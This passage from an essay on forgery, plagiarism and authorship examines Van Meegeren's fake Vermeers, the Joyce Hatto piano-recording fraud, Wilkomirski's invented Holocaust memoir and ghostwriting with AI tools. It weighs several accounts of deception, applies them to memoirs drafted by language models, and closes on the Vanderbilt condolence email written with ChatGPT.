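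Prices give a rough idea of how much the false belief was worth. *Jesus among the Doctors*, which Van Meegeren painted under guard when everyone knew whose work it was, fetched 3,000 guilders at auction, against about 1.3 million for *The Washing of the Feet*. The comparison is imperfect because he never finished or aged the picture, but that can hardly explain a more than four-hundredfold difference. The prices don't show whether buyers wanted beauty, prestige, a piece of history or a sound investment, but in every case they wanted it from a Vermeer. Van Meegeren relied on this point in 1945, when he answered the charge of selling a Vermeer to Göring by saying that Göring had never received one.

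## Joyce Hatto's recordings: genuine playing under a false name

Most people who learned who had painted *The Supper at Emmaus* also came to find it ugly, so it is hard to tell how much of its fall in reputation was due to the painter's name and how much to the picture itself. This problem mostly doesn't arise with the recordings that William Barrington-Coupe sold as the work of his wife, the English pianist Joyce Hatto (1928–2006). Other pianists had played every note. Critics thought the playing superb, and much of it still sounds superb now that its true source is known.

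### A hundred discs

Hatto had a modest career in the 1950s and 1960s and gave up concerts in the 1970s. Her husband ran a small label, Concert Artist. Cook and Sapp, in *Purely coincidental?*, counted 104 of her CDs on a retailer's website, most of them issued since 2003, with music from Scarlatti to Messiaen. The label said she made the recordings from 1989 until shortly before she died of cancer at 77. Richard Dyer of the Boston Globe called her "the greatest living pianist that almost no one has ever heard of".

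Some listeners had doubts. In January 2007 a member of an online newsgroup wrote that the pianist in Hatto's Mozart sonatas could not be the same one who played her Prokofiev, and the first reply suggested trading in those ears for another set. The critic Jeremy Nicholas had already challenged doubters in Gramophone magazine to produce evidence that would stand up in court, but nobody had any.

The evidence turned up by accident. In *Don't believe everything you hear*, Dervan describes how Brian Ventura, a financial analyst in New York, put Hatto's disc of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* into his computer. The music software looked the disc up in an online database and displayed the name of another pianist, László Simon. According to *The Challenge of Authenticity* (Giombini, 2020), the database recognised recordings by the lengths of their tracks. Ventura told a *Gramophone* critic, who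 compared the two discs and could hear no difference.

*Gramophone* sent both recordings to an audio engineer, Andrew Rose. Smith (2007) reported in *Masterpieces Or Fakes?* that the waveforms of ten of the twelve tracks matched Simon's, and that Rose traced an eleventh to a disc by Minoru Nojima. On another Hatto CD, someone had stretched a track by 15.112 per cent. When Rose reversed the stretch, the track matched a recording by Carlo Grante.

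Cook and Sapp had meanwhile found the same thing while comparing the length of each beat in recordings of Chopin's mazurkas. On their scale, 1 means two recordings lengthen and shorten the beats in exactly the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. For one mazurka, Arthur Rubinstein's recordings of 1939 and 1966 scored 0.773. Hatto's recording and one by Eugen Indjic scored 0.996, slightly higher than the score for two reissues of a single performance by a third pianist. Hatto's version ran 2.8 per cent slower than Indjic's, but this did not affect the score because the method compares relative timing. Cook (2014) recalls in *Between art and science* that the university was still worrying about the legal risks of publishing when Gramophone broke the story.

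Barrington-Coupe denied everything, then confessed within a fortnight in a letter to the head of Simon's record label. Smith (2007) summarises the letter in *'I did it for my wife'*. Barrington-Coupe said that Hatto's grunts of pain had spoiled her recording sessions, so he covered them with short patches from pianists who played like her, then used longer and longer patches. He said he wanted to give her the illusion of a great end to an overlooked career. He insisted that she knew nothing, which would mean that he deceived her too.

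That is hard to believe. Dervan listened to a long 2005 radio interview in which Hatto discussed the recordings, and thought she did not sound like someone who would fail to recognise her own playing. Hebblethwaite, in *Junk Shop Classical On Joyce Hatto*, adds that some of the discs were of concertos with an orchestra Barrington-Coupe had invented, and Hatto must have known she had never played with it. Devotion to his wife also does not explain why he issued a disc of mazurkas under the name of another pianist, Sergio Fiorentino. *Fiorentino Fakes*, from CHARM, the research centre where Cook and Sapp worked, shows that this disc also contained other people's performances.

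Barrington-Coupe never said whose recordings he had used, but enthusiasts have identified many of them. According to the website *Joyce Hatto*, which collects their findings, all of Hatto's CDs on the label are now thought to be fakes except for one work by Arnold Bax, which she recorded in 1970.

### The same recording under two names

Dutton (2007), in *Shoot the Piano Player*, points out that Hatto was a plagiarist, not a forger. To forge a piano recording, she would have had to play the music herself and sell it as a lost performance by someone famous, much as Van Meegeren put a great name on his own paintings. The Hatto discs were instead other pianists' recordings issued under an obscure name. Dutton concludes that her admirers "may have been fooled, but their opinions were not foolish", because the pianists they heard played beautifully.

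This makes the case an unusually clean test of whether origin matters. Goodman argued that knowing a picture is forged can help a viewer learn to see what is wrong with it. But however long people compare Hatto's Liszt with Simon's, they will find no difference in the playing, only the changes Barrington-Coupe made to hide the source.

A few critics reviewed the same recording twice. In 1992 Bryce Morrison wrote in Gramophone that Yefim Bronfman, playing Rachmaninov's Third Piano Concerto, sounded "oddly unmoved by Rachmaninov's intensely Slavonic idiom". When he reviewed the recording again in February 2007, believing it was Hatto's, he heard "a special sense of its Slavic melancholy" and ranked it "among the finest on record". Cook concludes that "we hear what we expect or even want to hear".

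One critic's change of view is limited evidence, since he may simply have changed his mind in fifteen years. The recording also won praise without Hatto's name. MusicWeb International's *Rachmaninov Concertos 2, 3 Bronfman* (2002) reviewed it under Bronfman's own name and rated it comparable with the best available. Still, Morrison reversed himself on the very quality he had found missing, which is at least suggestive.

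Christopher Howell, who reviews for the same site, changed his verdicts much less. In MusicWeb International's *A "Hatto Original"*, he compares his old review of Hatto's Brahms Second Concerto with a new one of the same performance under its true name, Vladimir Ashkenazy's. Both times he found it good but not a first choice. He also praised a Rachmaninov sonata highly, first as Hatto's and then as the little-known Tomás Kramreiter's. His verdict on the mazurkas stayed mostly the same too, though he liked them slightly better as Indjic's. This may have had nothing to do with the name, since he explains on MusicWeb International that the Hatto version had lost so much treble that some of the highest notes had vanished. He suspects that Barrington-Coupe wanted a more "feminine" sound.

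Howell's consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. He knew the second time that he was judging the same performances, and he remarked that nobody would believe him if he said they sounded quite different now. Morrison did not know, so he had no reason to stick to his earlier opinion. Howell also thinks he had not yet heard Hatto's life story when he first reviewed the Brahms. If the story influenced critics more than the name did, that review would have been free of the stronger influence.

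### Judging what somebody did

Dutton had published a theory of such cases in 1979, and by coincidence his main example was a recording of the *Transcendental Études*. A listener is dazzled by the pianist's speed and control. A friend then explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers speeded up the recording. The listener's enthusiasm evaporates, and Dutton argues that this is not snobbery:

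1. Every work of art is the result of something a person did. A dance audience watches this happen, while someone looking at a painting sees only what it produced.
2. What a person does can succeed or fail, and to judge which, one has to know what they were attempting and under what limits.
3. So understanding a work requires some knowledge of how it came about.
4. A forgery gives a false account of how it came about. It therefore misrepresents an achievement, and not just a name.

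To support the first step, Dutton borrows the philosopher John Dewey's example of an object that people admired as a primitive carving until it turned out to be a natural accident. They can still call it jagged, or even graceful, but no longer witty. The second step applies to fifteenth-century Italian painters, who had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak. Anyone can enjoy the colours in a Madonna by Ghirlandaio, but only someone who knows the rule can see that he made the cloak smaller and greyer to solve the problem of harmonising the red and blue.

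Dutton's main concern is misrepresented achievement, and a false name is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A musician who claims to be improvising but plays a piece prepared in advance misrepresents the achievement even under their own name. But Dutton allows that some stanzas attributed to Keats could turn out to be Shelley's without anyone having to think very differently of them.

The dazzled listener was misled because people assume that the pianist played the notes at the speed they hear. If everyone expected engineers to adjust the tempo, listeners would credit the engineers for the speed and nobody would be misled. Technology changes what counts as an achievement, which is why it is now unclear what someone achieves by prompting an image generator.

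Barrington-Coupe changed the speed of some tracks by as much as 20 per cent. When he sped up a track, listeners who marvelled at its speed were admiring something no pianist had done, as in Dutton's example. Slowing a track hid part of what the real pianist had achieved. But changes of two or three per cent, like those in the mazurkas, hardly affect the achievement, and he left other recordings at their original speed. Most of the playing was therefore genuine in the sense that mattered to Dutton's listener.

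Hatto's case would be much like that of Keats and Shelley if her name had merely replaced another good pianist's, but the discs also came with a claim about her life. Morrison wrote that some people would celebrate "an awe-inspiring triumph of mind over matter", since she had apparently mastered almost the whole piano repertoire in old age, between visits to hospital. Admirers also marvelled at how completely her style changed from one composer to the next. Each performance was a real achievement, but no single pianist had given them all. By the time Dervan wrote, Wikipedia listed 36 pianists whose work had appeared under her name.

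### Is the achievement in the music?

One objection to Dutton is that a listener may want only the sound. Giombini (2021), in *Music from Beyond (or How to Deal with a Musical Forgery)*, counts Lessing among the philosophers who think only the sound matters aesthetically. When critics learned in 1935 that the violinist Fritz Kreisler had written pieces he had presented as Vivaldi's and Tartini's, Kreisler replied, "The name changes, the value remains".

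Dutton answers that nobody, except perhaps infants, hears music as just a succession of pretty sounds. This goes too far. Someone who puts on Chopin while cooking may want nothing more, and such a listener lost nothing by buying a Hatto disc. But reviewers were also judging the pianist. Morrison praised Hatto's "poise in the face of one pianistic storm after another", a quality only a player can have. So the objection is right about some listeners, but it does not show that critics should ignore achievement.

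Giombini (2020) retells an example of Kant's that creates a different problem. Guests at a country party are enchanted by what they think is a nightingale, but lose interest when they learn that the song comes from a boy with a reed in his mouth. The boy has achieved more than a bird would have, so if people cared only about achievement, the guests should have been more impressed. Kant was writing about natural beauty, and Dutton could say that a theory of art need not cover it. Even so, people evidently also care about origins for reasons other than achievement.

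A more damaging objection is that achievement may be a fact about the artist rather than the work. A difficult climb does not improve the view from a mountain. Dutton has to reply that a work consists partly of what its maker did, and he does say that once people learn its achievement has been radically misrepresented, "it is no longer the same object". This is plausible for the playing itself, since a piano recording records somebody doing something. If nobody played that fast, the speed listeners admired was not an achievement of the performance they thought they were hearing.

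Hatto's illness and hospital visits, however, have no bearing on how well Simon played the études. Dutton's own essay supports this distinction. He imagines that an ordinary piece by Beethoven turns out to be an outstanding one by the lesser composer Louis Spohr, and says that people would then judge it differently only in relation to the composer's career. Howell did much the same with the Brahms concerto. He had thought it very creditable for an unknown pianist, but found it slightly disappointing from Ashkenazy, from whom "we have a right to expect more". So the objection succeeds against the part of the story about Hatto's life, which was most of what was false about the discs. Dutton's argument therefore fits his invented recording better than it fits the real scandal.

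By 2007 Dutton was also giving a different reason to care who is playing. Listeners want music to be "a bridge to another personality", so an interpretation by a 74-year-old near the end of her life will not sound quite the same to them as one by a 24-year-old competition winner. Many people do listen this way, which explains why they felt betrayed. But this kind of contact with another person can matter to a listener even when the playing is no great achievement.

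It also leads Dutton to admit that knowing a performer's back story can "subtly, or perhaps even crudely, affect our aesthetic response", though he is still convinced that the maturity he hears in Rubinstein's late recordings is really in the music. Morrison was presumably just as sure about the Slavic melancholy. A critic who knows who is playing may be unable to tell whether he is hearing such a quality or imagining it, and Dutton gives no way to find out. Comparing recordings without knowing the performers might help.

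The concession does not refute the 1979 argument, which concerns what critics ought to judge, not how well they judge it. If a false story can change what an expert hears, people have more reason to want the true one. But the concession weakens any claim that experts can recognise an achievement by ear. It also poses a problem for Koestler's theory that people who care about origins are snobs about famous names, because Bronfman was far better known than Hatto and got the worse review. There may have been another kind of snobbery, since Smith recalls that loving Hatto's recordings marked someone as a true piano aficionado.

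### Who lost what

Barrington-Coupe wronged listeners, the pianists he copied and their rivals in different ways, not all of them financial. Hebblethwaite, however, finds it hard to think of anyone who truly lost out, apart perhaps from the buyers and the embarrassed critics. Barrington-Coupe said the label had sold only 5,595 discs in the roughly ten months before he confessed, including some that were not Hatto's. The pianists he copied sold more once the story broke, and none of them sued.

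He deceived listeners about who was playing. The music they got was excellent, but some had bought the discs because of Hatto's story. The false name could also have misled scholars, since a study of how pianists play mazurkas could have counted Indjic's performance twice.

He deprived the pianists of credit. Kramreiter had recorded his Rachmaninov sonata in 1987, but Howell first praised the recording as Hatto's. Howell later called Kramreiter one of the most interesting discoveries among the "Hatto" pianists and thought he deserved to be performing more. By then Kramreiter's own disc was no longer on sale. Other pianists still have no credit because nobody has identified their recordings.

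Either of these wrongs can occur without the other. Dervan describes how Saga, a label Barrington-Coupe had worked with decades earlier, sold recordings it legitimately owned as the work of an invented pianist, "Paul Procopolis", because they were likely to sell better that way. Saga had stolen nothing, but its customers were still deceived. If Barrington-Coupe had instead sold Kramreiter's sonata as the work of an anonymous pianist, buyers would have believed nothing false about who was playing, but Kramreiter would still have had no credit. Even a pianist who agreed to let Hatto take the credit could not have agreed on the listeners' behalf to their being misled, just as Clara's willingness to write Daniel's letter did not stop Ruth from being deceived.

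Other pianists had to compete for reviews and buyers with someone who seemed able to play everything and was said to prefer recording without edits. Hatto's recordings sold so few copies that her rivals can't have lost much money to her, but a good review matters a great deal to a little-known musician. While Barrington-Coupe was still denying the fraud, he told a critic that a friend had compared Bronfman's Rachmaninov with Hatto's, which was the same performance, and thought Hatto's far superior.

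## The invented Holocaust memoir: when the false author may believe the story

Van Meegeren and Barrington-Coupe knew they were lying about what they sold, and both eventually confessed. Bruno Dössekker, a Swiss clarinettist and instrument maker, published a memoir of a childhood in Nazi concentration camps under the name Binjamin Wilkomirski. He had spent those years in Switzerland. He never confessed, and several people who studied the case think he believed his own story.

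### *Fragments* and its readers

The book came out in German in 1995 and in English the following year as *Fragments*. Its narrator, a small Jewish boy from Riga, sees a man killed who may be his father. He escapes to Poland, survives Majdanek and a second camp, and passes through a Kraków orphanage on his way to Switzerland, where adults tell him to forget it all. The Belgian association Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2018) notes that the story has almost no dates or places. But it describes rats running over heaps of corpses and starving babies who gnaw their fingers to the bone.

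Critics called it a classic. It won the National Jewish Book Award in the United States and prizes in London and Zurich, but sold fewer than 70,000 copies worldwide in its first four years, according to *Troubling the life narrative* (Bond, 2018). The Holocaust museum in Washington recorded the author's testimony on six videotapes in 1997, the German weekly Jungle World reported. He also contributed to Steven Spielberg's archive of survivor interviews, according to The Independent. Elena Lappin, who edited the magazine that gave him the London prize, thought when she met him that she was seeing "a writer who actually is his book". She later investigated him, and *The Boy Who Had Two Lives* (Lappin, 1999) is still one of the best sources on the affair.

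Before publication, the Swiss journalist Hanno Helbling wrote to warn the German publisher, Suhrkamp, that the author's real name was Bruno Dössekker and that the story did not fit his age. Suhrkamp halted production to investigate but, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Holocaust Fantasy*, accepted the author's explanation that Swiss officials had given him the name of a Swiss-born child. The Village Voice's *True or Faux* reports that his editor also consulted Holocaust experts, who believed the book because of its specific details. One of them, Lea Balint, ran an Israeli bureau for people who had lost their identities as children. She said he remembered people and things from the Kraków orphanage that he could not have known otherwise. Readers got only a short afterword, in which the author mentioned official papers with a different date of birth and said he was taking legal steps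 to annul them.

### Ganzfried and Maechler

In 1998 a magazine asked the Swiss writer Daniel Ganzfried for a profile of Wilkomirski. Ganzfried found documents showing that Yvonne Grosjean, an unmarried woman in Biel, Switzerland, had given birth to a son, Bruno, on 12 February 1941. The Dössekkers, a wealthy, childless couple in Zurich, had taken him in as a foster child in 1945 and adopted him in 1957. The magazine rejected the article as a "character assassination", but the weekly *Weltwoche* printed it that August. Ganzfried wrote that Wilkomirski had never been in a concentration camp except as a tourist. Wilkomirski replied that the Dössekkers must have given him another boy's papers.

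The following April, Wilkomirski's literary agency hired a historian, Stefan Maechler, to investigate. According to Penguin Random House's *The Wilkomirski Affair*, Maechler had unrestricted access to hundreds of documents and interviewed witnesses in seven countries. He concluded that Ganzfried was right. By early November 1999 the German and American publishers had both withdrawn the book. Swissinfo's *Zurich withdraws literary award* reported that Zurich later revoked its prize and called the book a freely invented autobiography, but did not ask for the 6,000 francs back. In 2002 the cantonal prosecutor found no evidence of criminal fraud. She had ordered a DNA test, which confirmed that Wilkomirski was Bruno Grosjean.

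Maechler also found that the invented childhood followed the real one quite closely. While Yvonne Grosjean was pregnant, a car hit her bicycle and left her with permanent brain damage. Officials sent her son to a series of foster families from the age of two. One foster mother had "seizures and rages" that terrified him. An official then persuaded Yvonne to give up all contact with the boy. In *Fragments*, the woman who brings the narrator to Switzerland and then disappears is called Frau Grosz, a name Lappin thinks echoes Frau Grosjean.

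### What a witness's word is worth

A memoir has testimonial value when readers can treat it as evidence from someone who was there. This is a form of origin-dependent value, because the same words lose it if their author was somewhere else:

1. A witness's report supports a claim because the witness would be much less likely to make it if the event had not happened.
2. Someone who was not there, and has no source of information about the event, is as likely to write the same thing either way.
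3. So that person's words give no support to the claim, even if the event did happen.

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that guards at a certain camp did a particular thing, and that a survivor would be nine times as likely to report it if it happened as if it did not. A survivor's report then raises the odds from 3:7 to 27:7, or a probability of about 79 per cent. An invented report is equally likely whether or not it happened, so it leaves the probability at 30 per cent. If the inventor took the scene from a survivor's book, a historian who counts both reports counts one witness twice, much as a scholar could have counted Indjic's mazurkas twice.

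It therefore doesn't help Dössekker that everything in *Fragments* could have happened to some child. Typical events are the easiest to borrow, and Lappin believes he took many of his "memories" from films. The experts who trusted his details made a related mistake, because accurate details show that an author knows something but not how he learned it. As an adult in Zurich, Dössekker had been close to a woman, called "Mila" in the book, who had lived in the Kraków orphanage as a girl. Lappin suspects that he first heard about the orphanage from her.

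Readers wanted information from the book, but like Ruth with her letter, they also cared about the person who had written it. Dössekker had suffered, so their sympathy was not entirely misplaced, but the child they felt it for did not exist.

False testimony can also harm genuine survivors. The Nation's *Holocaust Denial* connects the affair with people who cannot get compensation because they have no incontrovertible proof of what they went through. They depend on others taking their word. Each false testimony in an archive gives a careful historian a reason to trust undocumented testimonies slightly less. This resembles the damage that Irvin thinks forged paintings do to genuine ones. Some survivors' groups were angry at Ganzfried because they feared that his article would help Holocaust deniers.

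Some scholars think the book still has value as testimony, though not to the Holocaust. *Beyond the Question of Authenticity* (2001) draws on theories of trauma to argue that testimony has at best a tenuous relation to the events at its core, and that *Fragments* may bear witness to a different disaster. Bond, who is adopted herself, reads it as the troubled memoir of an adopted child. Maechler's findings make this plausible. But a reader with only the book would learn nothing about Swiss foster care, and would need Maechler's report to know which scenes reflect real events and how, so the evidence would come from the report and the book would only illustrate it.

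### Did Dössekker believe it?

Lappin spent nearly eight hours at Wilkomirski's farmhouse. He trembled and wept when he talked about the camps, and his partner said he moved his feet all night out of a habit of keeping rats away. Lappin left convinced. She later decided the book was fiction, but still found it hard to believe that anyone could fabricate such anguish. The Holocaust historian Israel Gutman told her that Wilkomirski had written a story he had "experienced deeply". The encyclopedia entry *Wilkomirski, Binjamin* concludes that he was less a confidence trickster than a troubled man who had come to believe in his invented past, and a commentary from NYU also takes the view that he believed it.

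There is a plausible account of how Wilkomirski could have believed his story. Shibasaki, in *The Wilkomirski Affair Reexamined*, emphasises his childhood trauma and the unreliability of memory, whereas most accounts emphasise a wish for attention. Maechler (2001), in *Wilkomirski the victim*, describes how he "acquired his memories" through contact with other people. In the report, Maechler named Wilkomirski's partner, a psychologist friend and a therapist among the people who helped make his fantasies more extreme.

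Dössekker took in new material easily. After an Israeli television film about him, a woman in New York said that his Frau Grosz reminded her of her late mother, but that her mother could not have travelled to Switzerland then. He asked for a photograph of the mother, "definitely recognised" her and wanted to keep the picture by his bed. He also said he had known another survivor, Laura Grabowski, in the camps. She turned out to be a fraud who had earlier published an invented account of satanic abuse.

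The evidence on the other side is more specific:

- When Yvonne Grosjean died in 1981, he claimed a share of her estate as her son.
- In July 1994, after he had delivered the manuscript but about a year before it appeared, he admitted in a fax that, according to Red Cross records, "Mila" had spent the war in hiding. The published book still has the two of them meeting in a camp.
- He told Ganzfried that he was circumcised. His former wife and a former girlfriend both said he was not.
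- He took a DNA test with Yaakov Maroco, a Polish Jew living in Israel who had lost a small son called Binjamin in Majdanek. It showed that they were not related, but they embraced as father and son in front of television cameras anyway. He refused a test with Yvonne Grosjean's brother.

The claim on the estate may be less damning than it looks, because it came fourteen years before the book. Betty Jean Lifton, a psychological counsellor whose review Bond discusses, thinks that he placed his childhood in the camps only after the claim took him to his dead mother's home. If so, the claim is evidence of what he knew in 1981, but he could still have believed the story by 1995. Maechler found that the story had grown step by step over decades, which makes such a late start less likely. He may also have already doubted his papers in 1981 and claimed what they entitled him to anyway.

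A fraud would refuse a test, but so would someone protecting a belief he badly needed. His answer about circumcision is harder to explain away, because it concerned his body at the time he was asked, and trauma does not make people misremember that. If the two women were telling the truth, he lied. But the lie would not settle whether he believed his story, because people who are sure of their innocence sometimes invent an alibi. On balance, the evidence best fits a man who believed the outline of his story and was prepared to lie about the details. Maechler could not establish whether the invention was deliberate, but he doubted Ganzfried's view that Dössekker was a calculating crook.

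### Sincerity and the three accounts

If he believed that he had been in the camps, then on the intent-based account he misled people about that but did not deceive them. The same holds on Carson's looser version. But an intention to deceive concerns a particular claim, so a man who sincerely believes he was in Majdanek can still deliberately deceive a journalist about whether he is circumcised, or readers about where he met "Mila". On the intent-based account, then, he may have deceived people about some of his evidence for the main claim, though not about the claim itself. That seems a fair description of him, but it leaves out what his readers most resent, which is that he left them with a false belief while avoiding the tests that could have corrected it.

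Tarsney's effect-based standard is easy to apply here. The register in Biel and the school records existed in 1995, and a single journalist later found enough of them to discredit the story. A reader who had seen them would have thought it very unlikely that the author had been in a camp, but the book made readers more likely to believe he had. The book was therefore deceptive about who wrote it. It may have moved some readers closer to the truth about what small children endured in the camps, so it was not necessarily deceptive about that. The verdict would be the same if Dössekker had known his story was false, so the standard is good enough for a publisher deciding whether to print a manuscript, but not for judging Dössekker himself.

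On the functional account, whether Dössekker deceived his readers depends on what his claim to be a witness was for. One could look at memoirs in general, where publishers print "memoir" on the cover because readers usually learn from it, correctly, that the author lived through the events. If Dössekker was using the label in this ordinary way, he made an error and did not deceive anyone, like a monkey that gives the leopard alarm because it has mistaken a bush for a leopard.

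Maechler thought society accepted the Holocaust, but not foster care, as a way for Wilkomirski to talk about terrible experiences. He also found a sense of belonging among victims that he had never had before. In Lifton's view, "Binjamin" could express a pain that nobody had taken seriously in Bruno. If he kept and enlarged the versions that brought this response, and people responded because they believed he had been in the camps, then the story lasted because it misled them. Like the Venetian women who used belladonna, he did not have to know that a false impression was getting him what he wanted.

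This reading fits Maechler's emphasis on other people's part in the story, but it rests on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The memoirist's partner might have listened just as kindly to an account of the foster mother's rages. The story may also have served mainly to explain his misery to himself. It would then have worked by misleading him, but its effect on readers could still count as deception under the functional account, just as a snake that plays dead to deter predators also deceives a passing hiker. So the memoir is probably deceptive under the functional account, though this is less secure than in the belladonna case, where experiments can at least test the link between wide pupils and arousal.

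### A word for the sincere false witness

"Reckless" is the right word, rather than "liar", for a man who believes what he says, and "mistaken" is too mild for one who has had so many warnings. A reckless person sees a serious risk of doing harm and goes ahead anyway. He need not want to harm anyone or believe that the harm will come.

Dössekker knew before publication that a journalist had challenged his identity and that Red Cross records contradicted a chapter of his book. People have no duty to check their memories of a family holiday, but Dössekker gave testimony to museums, spoke in schools and presented himself as one of several hundred child survivors with false papers. He therefore had a much stronger duty to check his memories than most people who write about their childhoods.

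If he was incapable of taking the doubts seriously, he did not really see the risk, and "negligent" would be more accurate than "reckless". His childhood is another reason to blame him less. Neither point makes his testimony better evidence. We can call the testimony "false witness" without deciding what was in his mind, and then use "reckless" or "negligent" to describe how he came to give it.

### Memoirs written by a language model

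A language model has no childhood to remember, so a memoir it writes can have testimonial value only if it records another person's memories instead of an invented life.

Suppose Ruth dictates her memories of forty years in classrooms, and a model arranges them into chapters. The book is her testimony to the extent that its content would have been different if her memories had been different. This can be true even if the model chose all the wording, as ghostwriters do in many honest memoirs.

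The trouble starts with small additions. Ruth says that the roof leaked in her first classroom, and the model turns this into a scene with a tin bucket, a smell of wet coats and a joke from the headmaster. These details are typical of leaking classrooms, but they didn't come from her, so they have no more value as testimony than the rats in *Fragments*, however accurate the rest of the chapter is. She can cross them out if she notices them. But reading a fluent draft of her own life several times could also alter her memory, as other people's suggestions seem to have altered Dössekker's. She might come to remember the bucket and sincerely give false testimony about it, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

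A publisher can guard against this more easily than Suhrkamp could. It can keep the recordings of what Ruth said, have someone compare the draft with them, and ask her about everything that appears only in the draft. This would catch the model's additions before she had time to adopt them as memories, but it would not catch her own false memories, which any memoir may contain.

Suppose a man who has never been to war asks a model for a soldier's memoir and publishes it as his own. He knows he did not live through any of it, so publishing it is deception on the intent-based account, and he is lying if he tells an interviewer that it all happened to him. The same text sold openly as a novel would deceive nobody about its origin. An expert reading the memoir may find it hard to tell that it is false. The encyclopedia entry *Fragments* suggests that Dössekker's book resembles the testimony of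 real child survivors because it shares "a way of remembering" with them, which may have come from his own frightening childhood. A model can learn a way of remembering from the memoirs it was trained on. Readers who want to defend *Fragments* as testimony to a different disaster can point to Dössekker's time in foster homes. The soldier's memoir has no such defense, because any real experience in it belongs to people other than its supposed author.

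A company might also set up a system that generates memoirs by invented people and sells them without anyone reading them first. Its owner, like Daniel with the letter service, may never have considered what buyers will think, and the three accounts differ on the books much as they did on his letter. But even if nobody counts as a deceiver on the intent-based account, an owner who prints "a true story" on the cover without checking is at least as reckless as Dössekker was, and cannot offer a false memory as an excuse.

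## The condolence letter and the ghostwritten speech: when convention removes the deception

Dössekker misled his readers about where his book came from, but Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, angered its students in February 2023 by telling them where an email of sympathy had come from.

### Vanderbilt's small print

On 16 February 2023, the diversity office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, emailed its students about a gunman who had just killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. Two deans and a graduate student signed the email. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), it called the shootings a "tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other". Small print at the bottom, in the style of an academic citation, read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's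 ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023".

Anderson, in *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?*, quotes a student who saw "a sick and twisted irony to making a computer write your message" about community. One of the deans apologised the next day for "poor judgment". The head of the college said she had not known about the email beforehand. Both deans stepped back from the diversity office while the university investigated.

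The note kept students who read it from being deceived about who had written the email. But the email was about caring for one another, and the note made it seem that the people who signed the email had not cared enough to find their own words.

It is less obvious that the senders had done anything unusual. The Prindle Institute's *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* compares the email with the letters that staff routinely draft for administrators to sign. One difference is that a staff member has to think about the dead students while drafting. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, holds that even a ghostwritten text used to reflect "a coherent cognitive source", so readers could at least assume that someone had thought it through. But the signers may have thought hard before and after they consulted ChatGPT, and the word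 "paraphrase" suggests that they reworded its answer. The note was weak evidence of indifference, but students had little else to judge by.

If the senders had left out the note disclosing their use of AI, probably few people would have complained. In two experiments described by the University of Michigan, researchers showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. Most people never considered that AI might have written a personal message, even if they used AI for their own writing. People who knew that AI had written it thought worse of the sender, so senders who disclose their use of AI face a harsher judgment that those who keep quiet usually avoid.

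### What an audience is entitled to assume

Ghostwriting is writing that one party produces and another presents as their own, with the writer's agreement. Anderson traces the English word to a 1908 newspaper story about a writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with her book. In the mid-twentieth century, scholars could still use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably. Today, most people who listen to a president's speech assume that speechwriters drafted it and that the president has read it and stands by it. Both assumptions are usually true, so the speech deceives few people.

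A love letter written for hire is different, even if the writer and the signer have the same agreement. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with Christian through letters that Cyrano writes for him. She has no reason to expect that someone else wrote them, and she forms her idea of Christian's mind from them.

Stated precisely, a signature or byline makes an implied authorship claim when three conditions hold:

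1. Someone familiar with the setting would conclude from the name that its bearer did a particular thing, such as choosing the words.
2. What this audience knows about the usual practice gives them good reason to conclude it.
3. The person using the name knows this, or could easily work it out.

The name misleads its audience if the claim is false and they get no correction they are likely to notice. Small print at the end of an email may not be enough. On the intent-based account, this counts as deception only if the signer also intends the audience to believe the claim.

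The test refers to "a particular thing" because a name on a text can imply that its bearer chose the words, agrees with them, or gave the matter some personal thought. People take a president's name on a speech to mean agreement, but a friend's name on a condolence letter to mean all three. An official condolence email falls in between, so people can reasonably disagree about whether an undisclosed draft by ChatGPT would have deceived Vanderbilt's students.

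Convention can also remove one of these claims but not another. Anderson mentions that Kristi Noem, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Readers of a politician's memoir may well expect a ghostwriter, but they are still entitled to assume the meetings in it took place.

Whether help is deceptive can also depend on how much of it there is. Anderson describes a nineteenth-century court case about a sculptor who had supposedly taken credit for his assistant's work. The judge accepted that an artist could honestly use some mechanical help, but said that beyond a certain point it became "dishonest". The judge had the sculptor make a bust to prove his skill.

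A custom removes the deception only if the particular audience knows about it. Suppose Daniel's friends all use chatbots to write their letters and assume everyone else does too. Ruth is retired and has never used one. The same letter might deceive her but none of his friends, and Daniel knows her well enough to realise this.

If Ruth also came to assume that a machine had written any letter she received, a machine-written letter from Daniel would no longer deceive her. But she would have no reason to treasure it as something he spent an evening writing, and if he did write one himself, she might not believe he had. The convention prevents deception by removing the belief that the sender wrote the letter, and much of a personal letter's value depends on that belief. A president's speech loses little when people assume someone else wrote it, because few people value it for who chose the words.

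Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* includes a warning that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) predicts that people will have to express more and more warmth to have the effect a plain message once had.

### Readers and writers disagree

There is no settled convention yet about using AI in personal messages. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), which draws on online posts about AI and romance, found that some partners were glad the sender had tried to "get it right", while others felt betrayed. Their reactions seemed to depend less on the use of AI than on whether they saw it as a sign of effort or a lack of it. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort.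 One nearly cried with gratitude when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. But everyone in that study had also used AI for such advice, and asking for advice doesn't necessarily mean having the AI write the message.

Larger studies suggest that most people are less forgiving. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies in which nearly 4,000 British participants judged people more harshly for giving tasks to AI, especially love letters, apologies and wedding vows. In five experiments reported by PsyPost, people felt guilty when they imagined presenting AI-written birthday cards or love letters as their own. Hass, who studies this guilt, says in TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* that it arises when "the recipient expects genuine personal investment". People who feel guilty for that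 reason already know that the recipient will assume they made that investment.

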